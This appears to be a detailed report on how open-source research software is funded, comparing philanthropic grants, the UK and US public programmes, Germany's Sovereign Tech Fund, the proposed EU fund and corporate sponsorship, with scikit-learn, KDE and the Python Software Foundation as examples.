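The first task is to adopt a common array standard so that MDAnalysis works directly with machine-learning packages and graphics processors. Some of this is adaptive maintenance, because SciPy and scikit-learn are moving towards the same standard and MDAnalysis would otherwise diverge from them. The second task, feeding very large remote datasets into model training, and the third, building an interface through which AI agents can run analyses, mostly add new capabilities. If the three tasks cost the same and all of the first counts as maintenance, maintenance gets about $83,000 of the $250,000. The other winners may divide their money differently, but their stated aims suggest that most of the $10.1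 million will go to new or improved capabilities.

There is a reasonable case for spending the money this way. Scientists who want to use MDAnalysis with machine learning write and maintain their own connecting code. If the library included this code, hundreds of groups could stop repairing their separate versions, as in the earlier example of the 500 research groups. A library that does not work with its users' other software will also eventually lose those users, even if it has few bugs.

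But each new interface adds code that somebody must maintain after the grant ends. AI agents are changing quickly, so an interface written for them in 2027 may need frequent repairs. A full-time engineer at $150,000 a year would cost more than the entire MDAnalysis grant, so there is little money for reviewing strangers' pull requests or answering questions.

EOSS also paid for new features. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Open Science Grants* describes one award as developing "extensive functionality" for Seurat, a toolkit for analysing single cells, and another as reorganising the code of libSBML, a library for biological models. The two funds differ in emphasis, since a proposal for maintenance alone fit EOSS's stated purpose better than it fits the new fund's priorities.

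### Public programmes in Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Software Sustainability Institute runs a grant competition called the Research Software Maintenance Fund, with money from UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. In the second round, 19 projects won a total of about £2.73 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the 19 projects funded through the Research Software Maintenance Fund* (August 2026). The average grant was about £144,000, close to the maximum of £150,000.

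Much of this work is maintenance. One team will finish moving a group of mapping tools from pandana, which nobody maintains any more, to a replacement. Another will convert gVirtualXray, which simulates X-ray images, from the ageing graphics interface OpenGL to its successor, Vulkan. A third will make the climate-modelling framework Isca easier to install and improve its automated tests. Twelve of the 19 projects support software that first came out in 2014 or earlier.

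Grants for maintaining software can also fund new features. One pays for a Python version of the interface to Apollo, an R package for modelling people's choices, partly to connect it with AI and machine-learning tools. The team will also write tests and documentation.

The British grants are generous per year but last no more than 12 months. A team that spends three months recruiting an engineer has nine months left for the work. The grants work well for a migration with a clear end or a team that already employs the right person, but poorly for continuous support.

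The US National Science Foundation (NSF) offers far more money for a different purpose. It expects to award $40 million through about 60 grants under its PESOSE programme, according to *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* (2026). Applications close on 2 March 2027, and only organisations in the United States may apply.

*Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, a summary by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes a grant programme that helps to create organisations that can manage open-source projects, and to make existing projects more secure. The programme has three tracks. About 30 grants of up to $300,000 will pay for planning such an organisation, about ten of up to $1.5 million for establishing or expanding one, and about ten more of up to $1.5 million for improving security. At the maximum amounts, the grants total about $39 million.

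A team could not count on these grants to pay for fixing ordinary bugs. NSF stated in the rules for PESOSE's predecessor that the programme was "not intended to fund the development of open-source products". Through Safe-OSE, a separate security programme, NSF sought long-term improvements in resilience and told applicants not to focus on "resolving known bugs", according to SustainOSS's *NSF Safety, Security, and Privacy of open source Ecosystems (Safe-OSE)*. NSF's approach has some logic, because a well-run organisation may later raise its own money for maintenance. Until it does, a library with a board and a security plan could still have nobody to review its pull requests.

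| Programme | Awards | Total | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOSS, by CZI's 2024 count | 193 | $51.8 million | $268,000 | $400,000 in the last round |
| Open Source for Science Fund, single-discipline tools | 10 | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Open Source for Science Fund, foundational libraries and joint work | 8 | $7.6 million | $950,000 | $1 million |
| UK Research Software Maintenance Fund, round 2 | 19 | £2.73 million | £144,000 | £150,000 |
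| PESOSE (expected) | about 60 | $40 million | $667,000 | $300,000 or $1.5 million, by track |

### Conditions attached to public money

Public money can come with conditions unrelated to software. In January 2025 the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the charity behind the Python language, applied to Safe-OSE for $1.5 million to make Python and its package index, PyPI, more secure. Techzine's *Python Foundation declines substantial grant* reports that this was the PSF's first application for government funding.

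After NSF recommended the proposal for funding, the PSF learned that it would have to promise not to run programmes promoting DEI, or what the terms called "discriminatory equity ideology", in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. Even if this banned only what was already illegal, the promise covered everything the PSF did, including work the grant did not fund, and NSF could "claw back" money if it found a violation, as TechRadar's *Python rejects $1.5m US government grant to avoid compromising ethics* explains.

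The Python Software Foundation (PSF) withdrew its application later that year. In *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, the foundation argued that it could not accept the terms because its mission includes supporting a "diverse and international community" of programmers. The terms also carried a financial risk. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out, in a piece with the same title, that the PSF's annual budget was under $6 million. If NSF had demanded the grant back after the PSF had spent it, the bill could have exceeded a quarter of that budget.

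A member of the PSF's online forum proposed a separate foundation that would do only technical work and could therefore accept such grants. Another replied that the same restrictions would make it risky for that foundation to work with the PSF. Fiscal hosts face a related difficulty because, under comprehensive sponsorship, a host's promise about "any and all activity" could bind every other project it sponsors.

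Private funders also set conditions, which can conflict with the government's. Applicants in the last EOSS round had to describe their work on diversity and inclusion, and CZI had earlier given 14 grantees money specifically for such work. A project that expanded this work to satisfy a private funder in 2023 could have found that it made government money harder to get in 2025.

### Joint decisions by funders

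A project that needs money usually has to apply to several funders, each with its own forms, deadlines and reviewers. *Understanding and Advancing Research Software Grant Funding Models*, a 2025 paper in *Open Research Europe*, argues that this wastes applicants' and funders' effort and distributes money badly. It proposes that funders make more decisions jointly, either through a central body or through agreements between separate funders.

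*An Open Community-Driven Model For Sustainable Research Software* (2023) had already suggested a foundation that would hold money for several agencies and distribute it under common criteria. In the last EOSS round, CZI, Kavli and Wellcome cooperated more loosely. Each team applied once, all three funders considered every proposal, and they decided who would pay for each project only after choosing the winners. The Open Source for Science Fund goes further by pooling the money.

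Funders could save applicants time by running a joint competition. Suppose that 100 projects apply separately to three funders, each of which can afford ten grants. The teams write 300 proposals, and a few popular projects may win two or three grants while others get none. In a joint competition, the teams write 100 proposals and the funders can support 30 different projects. If a proposal takes 60 hours and an hour is worth $60, the teams save 200 × 60 × $60 = $720,000 worth of time.

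With a joint panel, however, a project has only one chance. If the panel undervalues a type of software, its maintainers can't apply to a second panel with different tastes. Legal differences between funders also remain. In the last EOSS round, companies and projects with fiscal sponsors could receive money from only some of the three charities. Public agencies may be even harder to include, since they could impose conditions like those the PSF refused.

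Governments have so far given the new fund more advice than money. In October 2026 the Open Source for Science Fund (2026) announced that the data science office of the US National Institutes of Health had become a supporter. The two will study the needs of research software and consult its maintainers, but the fund did not mention any contribution to grants. Coordination without new money would save effort, but most of the 423 teams would still have gone without a grant.

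### Whether short grants only postpone the gap

A more basic objection is that a two-year grant only delays the funding gap by two years. *An Environment for Sustainable Research Software in Germany and Beyond* (2020), a position paper, accepts project grants but also calls for separate funding for sustained maintenance. Reviewers for the last EOSS round asked applicants how they would sustain the work after the grant ended, but the maintainers of many libraries had no realistic option except another grant.

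Of the 19 pieces of software named in the new fund's awards, at least 12 also appear in CZI's list of projects that EOSS supported, including scikit-learn, Galaxy, Seurat and MDAnalysis. This overlap suggests that the projects still needed funding after their earlier grants. Maintenance never ends, so repeat funding is roughly what these libraries need and doesn't mean that the earlier grants failed.

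The timing was also poor, because neither EOSS nor its successor had a call open between October 2023 and May 2026. A two-year EOSS grant that began on the earliest start date in the last round would have ended in May 2026, and MDAnalysis's new grant starts in December. A team that held one after the other would have had to cover six months of salary from other sources or let its engineer go. Teams that missed out in November have no such grant coming.

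Short grants work better when another source of funding is ready to replace them. According to Strasser and Hertweck, PsychoPy, a program for running psychology experiments, used EOSS money to keep going until its own revenue could support it. Short grants can also pay for work that doesn't need repeating for years, such as gVirtualXray's move to Vulkan, which should make later upkeep cheaper. Neither use helps much with a library that earns nothing and gets new bug reports every week.

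The Open Source for Science Fund may be temporary. Biohub hopes it will become "a lasting, shared foundation for science", while Renaissance Philanthropy describes the funds it builds as "time-bound". The first round committed about half of the initial $20 million. Without new donors, the rest would pay for roughly one more round of the same size, not counting the fund's running costs.

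## How Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund commissions maintenance

Governments can also contract for software maintenance, as they do for bridge repairs. Germany has done this since 2022 through the Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on open-source components that much other software relies on. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body created in 2024, runs the fund and several smaller programmes. OSOR's *Funding open source* (2025), a case study from the EU's open-source observatory, traces the idea to a promise in Germany's 2021 coalition agreement. It became urgent after the discovery of a security flaw in Log4j, a volunteer-maintained library that governments and companies around the world depended on.

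### From application to payment

Staff at the Sovereign Tech Fund look for neglected technologies and approach their maintainers. Maintainers can also apply at any time. In a review of its first year, the fund reported that it had judged 195 technologies worth funding, about 100 from its own research and 95 from applications. By then it had funded 40 projects. Scouting has an advantage over an open competition because maintainers overwhelmed by bug reports are the least likely to have time to write a proposal.

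The application itself is fairly short. The form that the Sovereign Tech Fund (2024) used allowed 900 words for the planned work and asked for a rough estimate of the hours, the cost, the number of months and who would do it. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* page for applicants, the process then has three stages:

1. Staff check that the application meets the basic rules and assess it against six criteria (up to 10 weeks).
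2. A programme manager works through the plan with the applicants to settle what they will do, and outside experts give their views before the final choice (up to 8 weeks).
3. The agency checks legal compliance and draws up a contract (up to 8 weeks).

That is about six months, slightly faster than the last EOSS round, and applicants don't have to wait for a call to open. But politics can delay decisions. In 2025, when parliament had not passed a budget before the election, the agency warned that decisions could take several months longer.

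The contract, which falls under German public procurement law, divides the work into milestones, and the fund pays the team as it completes each one. A programme manager follows the work and reviews what the team delivers. Progress reports can be informal, with links to the code, but the team must write a final report on what it did, what went wrong and what should come next.

Under a commission, the state pays for work once it is finished, whereas a typical grant supports the applicant's own plan and the funder asks afterwards how the team spent the money. Suppose a software library's team sells the fund a year of work for €120,000, with €40,000 due in April for an automated test suite, €40,000 in August for supporting a new network protocol and €40,000 in December for rewriting old security code. If a new version of Python breaks the library in May and the team spends two months on repairs,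 the protocol work and the payment for it will be late. The fund won't pay for the repairs unless the contract included them.

Commissions work well for tasks that both sides can describe in advance, but poorly for the daily work of reviewing changes submitted by strangers and answering questions.

Procurement law is another difficulty because, as OSOR notes, it tends to make price the main basis for choosing a supplier. Hiring the cheapest programmer doesn't help if a project's maintainers reject the changes. The fund reduces this risk by requiring applicants to be a recognised part of the software's community or to have its backing.

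### What the fund will buy

The agency's page for applicants gives the main rules, and Kindora's directory of funders still listed them in May 2026 under *Sovereign Tech Fund*.

- Anyone must be free to use, change and pass on the code. Licences that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) or the Free Software Foundation approves are acceptable. Documentation licences may not forbid commercial use or modified versions.
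- The work must cost more than €50,000, which is over 800 hours at €60 an hour. A package that needs three weeks of repairs would have to look elsewhere, for instance to NumFOCUS's small development grants.
- No other public body may have paid for the same activities. A library with a British government grant for moving to a new graphics interface could not charge the fund for that move, but it could still sell the fund a test suite. Private grants are not a bar.
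- The software must be a base technology, meaning one that is vital for developing other software or for running digital networks. Examples include libraries for programming languages, package managers and encryption. The fund does not pay for prototypes and is "currently not looking for user-facing applications" such as messaging apps.

Applicants can live anywhere. Staff consider how widely other technologies use the software, which parts of society rely on it, how the public would benefit, whether the plan is realistic and whether the applicants have the skills for it. They also consider whether the work lacks other funding, which counts in a project's favour and is an unusual criterion for a funder.

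The fund's rules allow proposals for "developing or maintaining" a base technology, so it can pay for more than maintenance. The rules ban prototypes, which excludes new software but not new features in existing software.

### How much the fund spends

By late 2024 the fund had invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies, according to *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, an article by two of the agency's leaders, Groh and Krakenbürger. That is about €390,000 per technology, well above the average EOSS grant. In June 2025, OSOR reported a total of over €24.6 million, a small rise that fits with that year's budget delays. The current total must be a good deal higher, given the agency's budget since then, but the fund's public figures do not include a more recent one.

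The fund's annual budget grew from €3.5 million in 2022 to €11.5 million in 2023 and €17 million in 2024. *Kein Moos für Open Source* (Menhard, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the government's draft budget for 2027 sets aside €27.4 million for the agency as a whole, about €370,000 less than the year before. Not all of that money will reach maintainers. The fund's budgets for 2023 and 2024 alone came to €28.5 million, €5 million more than it had invested since it began, so some of the money evidently went to running costs or other programmes, or was still unspent.

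Demand for funding is much larger than supply, though it is hard to say by how much. The fund counted 142 applications worth €95 million in the first six months after it opened its application platform in March 2023. By late 2024, it had counted over 500 submissions worth €114 million. If both figures are right, the later 360 or so asked for an average of only about €53,000, barely above the minimum, so the two totals probably measure different things.

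### What KDE sold to the fund

KDE is a 30-year-old project best known for Plasma, a Linux desktop. In May 2026 the fund announced that it would pay KDE €1,285,200 across 2026 and 2027, according to GamingOnLinux's *KDE gets over €1 million in funding from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2026). That sum equals €1,080,000 plus Germany's 19% value-added tax. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the fund is buying a service, since the state taxes sales of services and generally does not tax true grants. If so, €205,200 of the award goes back to the state as tax.

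KDE listed the twelve tasks the money is for in a forum post, *Sovereign Tech Fund invests over €1 million in KDE software development*. Two improve automated testing, one for the desktop and one for KDE's email and calendar software. Adding support for IMAP4rev2, a newer version of the protocol for reading email, is adaptive maintenance. A factory reset for KDE Linux and push notifications for WebDAV, a protocol for sharing files, are new features. Several others, such as better backups and configuration management, could be either maintenance or new features. None of the twelve is general bug-fixing or reviewing contributions.

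A desktop is clearly user-facing software, which the fund has a rule against. In the announcement by KDE (2026), Fiona Krakenbürger, the agency's technical director, defended funding one because desktops are "the primary way people access and use digital services". A participant in the forum discussion added that the fund mainly pays for the underlying libraries and frameworks, and that some of the new tools are for administrators of large installations. The rule therefore seems to leave room for user-facing software that matters enough to public bodies.

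In *An Agency, A Need of Sovereignty, and KDE's Will to Conquer*, a talk at KDE's annual conference, Ottens and Graham (2026) said the aim was to bring KDE closer to being ready for large enterprises and public institutions. Both speakers work for software companies that helped members of KDE's association prepare the proposal. A volunteer team without such partners would probably struggle to estimate the cost of twelve tasks over two years.

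### Paying people instead of projects

The agency has a separate programme, the Sovereign Tech Fellowship, for work that is hard to specify in a contract. It pays individuals to maintain software rather than paying projects to complete a list of tasks, so in principle fellows can fix problems as they arise.

The Sovereign Tech Agency's fellowship began as a one-year pilot with six maintainers. The next round offered up to twelve places from May 2026 and was also open to community managers and technical writers. There were up to six additional places for technical writers in a "documentation sprint", according to the agency's *Investing in the infrastructure of the 21st century*. The wider programme fits the needs maintainers described in the EOSS evaluation.

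The fellowship is still a small part of the agency's budget. Twelve full-time posts at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier would cost $1.8 million. The agency mostly pays for defined work.

### The proposal for an EU fund

Several organisations want the European Union to copy the German model. The proposal for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund comes from *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, a feasibility study by Gates, Tridgell and colleagues. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels association that promotes open source, published the study in July 2025. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) repeats the study's main request, for at least €350 million over seven years. That is at least €50 million a year for 27 countries, and €50 million is not quite twice the German agency's budget. OSI has also asked the European Commission for such a fund, to pay for maintenance and new features.

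*The EU Open Source Strategy*, part of the European Commission's 2026 package on technological sovereignty, promises an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" for critical components. *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, a blog post about the package, puts its open source funding at €2 billion over seven years and notes that the strategy is not a law. That sum has to cover much more than maintenance, because the strategy covers everything from research to product adoption.

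A pilot is already under way as one of the first projects of the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium through which EU member states build shared digital tools, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the pilot and has been asking developers what needs support. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* was open until 30 November 2026 to people inside and outside the EU. Respondents could name one to three important technologies and describe the difficulties in sustaining them. The survey was not an application for money, and the agency did not promise to invest in the technologies named.

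The EU and the agency are jointly funding the pilot through the EU's Digital Europe programme, but the survey's description of it gives no amount. The €350 million remains a request. Germany's draft budget for 2027 has no separate line for the consortium's work. Menhard reports that the agency and ZenDiS, a government centre for digital sovereignty, must therefore support it from their existing budgets. Funding the European pilot could then leave less money for German commissions.

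NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026) reports that an official from the office of the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty listed the strategy's next steps at a policy summit in Brussels on 16 November 2026. The list included a catalogue of open-source products, guidance for public buyers and a study of which dependencies are most at risk, but no budget for maintainers.

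### Evidence on what commissions achieve

*Measuring the Invisible* (2026) is an attempt to estimate the German fund's causal effect on the projects it pays. It found significant increases in commits (recorded changes to the code), new and merged pull requests, and new issues (bug reports and requests for changes). The money appeared to mobilise existing developers, but it did not widen the group of contributors or help projects clear their backlogs faster.

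The rise in commits is only modest evidence of success, since a team paid to write code will write more of it. Users care whether the software breaks less often, and commits do not measure that. The finding on backlogs is more informative about maintenance. If new issues arrive faster and the team clears old ones no faster, the backlog may even grow. However, the fund mostly buys specific improvements, so it would be unfair to call a commission a failure for not doing work outside its contract. The paper recommends matching the measures to each programme's objectives.

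*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne et al., 2024) explains that these impacts are hard to measure because projects vary widely, as do funders' methods and aims. For example, a mature encryption library may need only 20 careful changes a year while a young data-analysis package needs 2,000, so a jump in commits could be a good sign in one project and a warning in the other. The toolkit is a guide to choosing and interpreting measures and does not show that the fund works. It draws on Osborne and colleagues' experience of evaluating public funding, including at the agency, which describes it as a co-authored paper.

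Researchers could test the fund's effect by comparing how quickly maintainers fixed serious security flaws in the 40 projects from its first year and in the roughly 150 technologies that its staff considered important but had not yet paid for. This is similar to the comparison with near misses suggested for EOSS. Staff may have chosen the most urgent cases or the best-organised teams first, which would skew the results, but the comparison would still be closer to what the fund is trying to achieve than a count of commits.

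### Sovereignty as a reason to pay

Unlike any of the 500 research groups in the earlier example, a state is a large enough user to benefit even if it pays the full cost of maintenance. If a flaw in one library can stop ministries, hospitals and power companies at the same time, preventing that is cheap for a government, even if the rest of the world benefits for free. This security argument for the fund explains why German taxpayers pay maintainers in other countries.

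The sovereignty argument is about dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) says that suppliers outside the EU provide more than 80% of the digital technology the bloc uses, counting infrastructure and intellectual property as well as products and services. If a foreign company raises its prices or stops issuing updates, a government that uses open-source software can hire someone else to maintain it. According to figures in Menhard's article, Germany's federal administration spent €481.4 million on Microsoft licences in 2025, almost 18 times the agency's draft budget for 2027.

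These arguments can persuade a parliament that would not pay for a software library for its own sake, but they also make maintainers' income depend on political fashion. At a summit in November 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz described Google's proprietary cloud as a truly sovereign solution because Google invests in Germany and Europe. By that definition, sovereignty does not require open-source software. OSOR had warned in 2025 that attention could shift to AI from basic components, including the ones AI systems rely on. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, complained to Menhard that even PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the web programming language PHP, had not woken the government up. The fund's most recent award to the PHP Foundation was €223,680.

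The stronger objection for research software is that these arguments favour whatever serves the state and industry. At the Brussels summit, one panel argued that sovereignty should be about users and democratic control as well as where technology comes from. The fund's criteria show how scientists could lose out, though the panel was not talking about them in particular. The page for applicants lists education, health care, energy, industry and journalism as sectors that might rely on a technology, but does not list research. NumPy would do well under these criteria because so much other software depends on it. Wide use in other technologies would be harder to show for MDAnalysis, or for a tool that only AI safety researchers use.

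Researchers benefit indirectly from repairs to package managers, compilers and encryption, because their programs depend on these too. But these are only the lowest layers of their software. The specialised libraries on top, where a fault is most likely to spoil a scientific result without anyone noticing, would still need another source of money.

The EU survey was slightly more open to research software, because respondents could name components that support a single sector. The technologies also had to be relevant to member states and fit the EU's strategy. Supporters of a simulation library could argue that European drug research depends on it, but that is harder to explain to a finance ministry than a security flaw in software the ministry itself runs.

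## Company sponsorship, staff time and endowments

A company that depends heavily on a library can gain from paying for all of its upkeep. Osborne (2024), in *Public-private funding models in open source software development*, calls the private sector the largest funder of open-source software to date. Companies sponsor maintainers directly, give money to foundations, pay their own employees to work on a project, and donate services such as hosting. These forms of support differ in who chooses the work and how suddenly they can stop.

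### Sponsoring maintainers directly

A direct sponsor sends money to a maintainer or project, often monthly, and lets the maintainer decide how to use it. A cut to the sponsor's budget can end this support within a month.

Much of this money goes through GitHub Sponsors, which the code-hosting site GitHub started in 2019. It has passed $100 million in total and supports over 70,000 maintainers and organisations, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. That averages about $1,400 each over seven years, or 24 hours of work at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. Giving has sped up, from nearly two years for the first $10 million to five months for the latest $10 million.

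In 2022 organisations provided nearly 40% of sponsorship money, and their average sponsorship was worth almost 15 times an individual's, which means they made only about 4% of sponsorships. A maintainer who loses one company's sponsorship may therefore need about 15 new individual sponsors to replace it.

Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors in other programs, gives more than most. Miricioiu (2026), in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, announced in October that the company had raised its yearly budget for open source from $750,000 to $1 million. Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) gives the breakdown:

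- $495,000 went through thanks.dev, a platform that identifies a company's dependencies and pays their maintainers.
- $305,000 went to foundations and similar organisations, including $60,000 for the Python Software Foundation (PSF) and $10,000 for NumFOCUS.
- $100,000 went through ecosyste.ms Funds, which supports critical packages in several programming languages.
- $100,000 went to developers and projects that Sentry's Syntax team chose.

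Automatic payments mean a company doesn't have to judge hundreds of projects one by one, but if the software fails to detect a library, its maintainer gets nothing, however much the company relies on it. Sentry has worked with researchers to find "phantom dependencies", components that the usual tools overlook.

Sentry also started the Open Source Pledge. According to Sentry, members promise to pay the maintainers of the software they depend on $2,000 a year for every engineer they employ. A company with 75 engineers would pay $150,000 a year, the cost assumed earlier for one full-time maintainer. *Another year, another $750,000 to Open Source maintainers* (Whitacre, 2026) reports that members had paid $4.5 million by January 2026, about 15 months after the launch.

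OpenAI committed more than $160,000 in June 2026 to maintainers of tools it uses. This is slightly more than one maintainer costs per year, and it will be divided among several projects. Astral, a maker of Python tools whose open-source fund OpenAI later took over, originally pledged $26,000 for the fund's first year but gave $70,000, and then pledged another $44,000.

### Gifts to foundations

When a company gives to a foundation, it usually sets the amount and the broad purpose, and the foundation's staff choose the work. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google's parent company owns DeepMind, so the seven donors represent five corporate groups. AWS gave $2.5 million, but the announcement does not break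 down the other $10 million by donor.

Two security programmes within the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already made over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million, an average of nearly $290,000 each, which is similar to the average EOSS grant. The announcement gives no end date for the new money.

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to give the PSF $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security (Willison, 2026, *13th January 2026*). A few months earlier, the PSF had withdrawn an application to the US National Science Foundation for the same amount.

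The Python Software Foundation (PSF) warned in *Connecting the Dots* that it had about six months of running costs left in late 2025, and that companies' support had not kept up with their use of Python. Appeals to ordinary users had raised over $135,000 from more than 1,400 donors after the withdrawn application became public. Anthropic's $750,000 a year is more than five times that amount.

Some of Anthropic's money will pay for new tools that automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI, and for a collection of known malware to help design them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. The Python Software Foundation says the gift will also support its core work, including running PyPI and the Developer in Residence programme, which supports contributions to CPython, the standard version of Python. The foundation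 can therefore spend part of the money on ordinary maintenance, but it will need a renewal or another donor in January 2028.

### Employees who maintain a project

Companies also let or require employees to work on open-source projects. The employer decides what they work on, although the project's maintainers can refuse their changes. A salaried maintainer is more secure than one with a two-year grant. The work can last for many years, but it can end when the employer cuts jobs, moves the employee to another team or stops using the software. A company that releases its own tool, such as an AI lab that releases a safety tool, may employ everyone authorized to maintain it.

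The chip company Nvidia sponsors a full-time maintainer of scikit-learn, according to Osborne. That maintainer is building a plug-in to let scikit-learn use other computing systems, including Nvidia's chips. The work is useful to many scientists and gives them a reason to buy Nvidia's products. Company-sponsored developers on the project generally make focused contributions, such as new features, that the company and the other maintainers agree on.

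In May 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat made the largest recent promise of staff time, a $5 billion commitment to open-source security that involves more than 20,000 engineers. At $150,000 a year each, the engineers would cost $3 billion a year, so the $5 billion is unlikely to be a fund that maintainers can apply to. Techzine's *IBM and Red Hat invest 5 billion in the future* reports that the engineers will work on the original projects alongside their communities, but that companies will buy the tested fixes by subscription. IBM and Red Hat therefore have a commercial reason to continue while the subscriptions sell, but less reason to fix software that no customer uses.

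### Donated services

In-kind support can be worth more than a company's cash gifts. The network company Fastly has delivered PyPI's packages to users for free since 2013. A participant in the PSF's forum estimated that this would cost millions of dollars a year at commercial rates. The PSF's annual budget is under $6 million, so it could hardly pay for the service itself.

When a company donates services, it decides what to offer, and the recipient cannot turn free bandwidth into a maintainer's salary. Such support can continue for a decade without anyone negotiating a new grant, but if it stops, the recipient must quickly find a replacement or shut down a service. Demand also keeps rising. Linuxiac reports that the Python Software Foundation's spending on AWS computing was about 69% higher than in July of the previous year, partly because of automated development tools.

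Credits for AI services are a newer form of company sponsorship. In mid-2026, OpenAI offered maintainers credits for its coding agent, Codex, according to *Issue #10* (2026) of OSS Funded, a newsletter about open-source funding. Credits cost the company less than their list price and may attract future customers, but they save a maintainer money only if the agent does work the maintainer would otherwise have paid for.

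### How scikit-learn combines company and public money

Osborne studied scikit-learn because it had nearly every kind of funding at once. The study draws on 25 interviews with maintainers, company sponsors and French officials between November 2021 and April 2023, along with visits and documents. Interviews are good for learning how funders and maintainers dealt with each other, but they cannot show whether the library would have been worse without a particular funder.

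Inria, a French public research institute, had supported scikit-learn since 2010 with an estimated €1.5 million in salaries, grants, office space and computing, or about €115,000 a year. Companies could join a consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year, and members have included Microsoft, Intel, the insurer AXA and the fashion house Chanel. Three €50,000 memberships bring in €150,000, roughly what a full-time maintainer costs. Small donations through NumFOCUS paid for extras such as events and an internship.

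Member companies could raise their needs in two committees, but the technical committee could not overrule a decision that the maintainers broadly agreed on or had passed by a two-thirds vote. One sponsor asked for documentation changes that two maintainers regarded as free advertising, and the maintainers found the request unacceptable. A dispute had also ended one company's membership. Because the project had several members, it could lose one without losing all its company funding.

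In November 2021 the French government announced €32 million for scikit-learn and other open-source data tools, over 20 times what Inria had spent on the library in 13 years. Officials first wanted scikit-learn to expand into deep learning as a "sovereign" alternative to the American libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers refused and insisted that enough of the money go to maintenance. The officials conceded on deep learning, but they also wanted the free tools not to compete with French companies, which is hard when a free tool is an alternative to a paid one.

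The grant money was also slow, and none had arrived seventeen months after the announcement. Scikit-learn could wait because it had other income, but its maintainers worried that a project with less money might not survive such a delay. They still valued the grant because it let them plan hiring and technical work over a longer period than company sponsorship did.

Osborne concludes that mixed funding protects a project's independence. This is plausible, since scikit-learn's maintainers could refuse both an advertiser and a ministry. But scikit-learn had over 2,700 contributors, a public institute behind it and users in many large companies. A small library has less bargaining power and may not have the staff to deal with a consortium, a ministry and a charity at once.

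Even scikit-learn had received no direct funding from Google, Meta or AWS, all large users, although their employees sent in bug reports and code. Its community manager, François Goupil, told Osborne that these contributions were useful but gave maintainers more to review. He would have preferred the companies to sponsor a maintainer or join the consortium. OpenBLAS, a mathematical library that scikit-learn and many other projects rely on, had only two maintainers.

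### Whether companies pay mainly for security and their own dependencies

The main cash gifts described above, along with a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic, roughly show what companies pay for. The Apache Software Foundation (2026), which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, announced the Anthropic gift in April.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven technology companies | Linux Foundation | $12.5 million | Security |
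| Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Mainly security, with some core work |
| Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Infrastructure, security and community |
| Sentry | Maintainers and foundations | $1 million | Mainly dependencies and foundations |
| OpenAI | Maintainers of tools it uses | over $160,000 | Its own dependencies |

The total is about $16.7 million. Three quarters of it is for security alone, and with the PSF gift included, 84% is mainly for security. Payments directed to dependencies or critical packages come to about $755,000, less than 5% of the total, counting all of Sentry's money through thanks.dev and ecosyste.ms. But funding security and funding dependencies overlap, because the companies that gave to the Linux Foundation also run Linux and Python and would suffer from security flaws in either.

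The five announcements in the table are not a representative sample, because large gifts get the most publicity. The table also leaves out salaries, which may be worth much more than all the gifts together. It still supports the claim that the biggest recent cash gifts are mainly for security.

Companies have other motives too. Sentry's Syntax team gave $5,000 each to FreeCAD, a design program, and Jellyfin, a home media server, neither of which is an obvious dependency of an error-tracking service. The scikit-learn consortium's members wanted to support a library they used, but Goupil said sponsorship also made them more attractive to programmers they hoped to hire. This may matter most to firms without a strong reputation in AI, which could help explain why an insurer and a fashion house joined.

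This emphasis on security, like the German fund's criteria, favours other software over specialised research libraries, whose bugs can corrupt results without creating a security vulnerability. Payments based on dependencies help such a library only if companies also use it. NumFOCUS, which hosts many of these tools, received 1% of Sentry's budget.

### What sponsorship does to maintainers' work

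*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used GitHub Sponsors to study whether money changes what developers do. It compared up to 14,892 developers who had signed up to receive sponsorship with 87,310 randomly chosen users who had not. It measured how each group's activity changed after the programme began, and gave more weight to users without sponsorship profiles who resembled the developers who had signed up.

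Signing up for sponsorship was associated with an increase of over 50% in new repositories (collections of code), issues opened and commits. The increase occurred whether or not anyone paid, so the hope of money or recognition may have been enough. The weighting cannot rule out that developers signed up when they were already planning to do more open-source work.

Among developers who had signed up for sponsorship, those who received it then created fewer new repositories and did less community work, such as opening issues, but they did not make fewer commits. Conti and colleagues suggest that payment weakened developers' own enthusiasm for open source. They also found no clear change in activity when GitHub ended its sponsorship matching, which had added up to $5,000 to some developers' income in their first year. This is weak evidence about the effect of a full salary, which is different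 from a few thousand dollars on top of another job.

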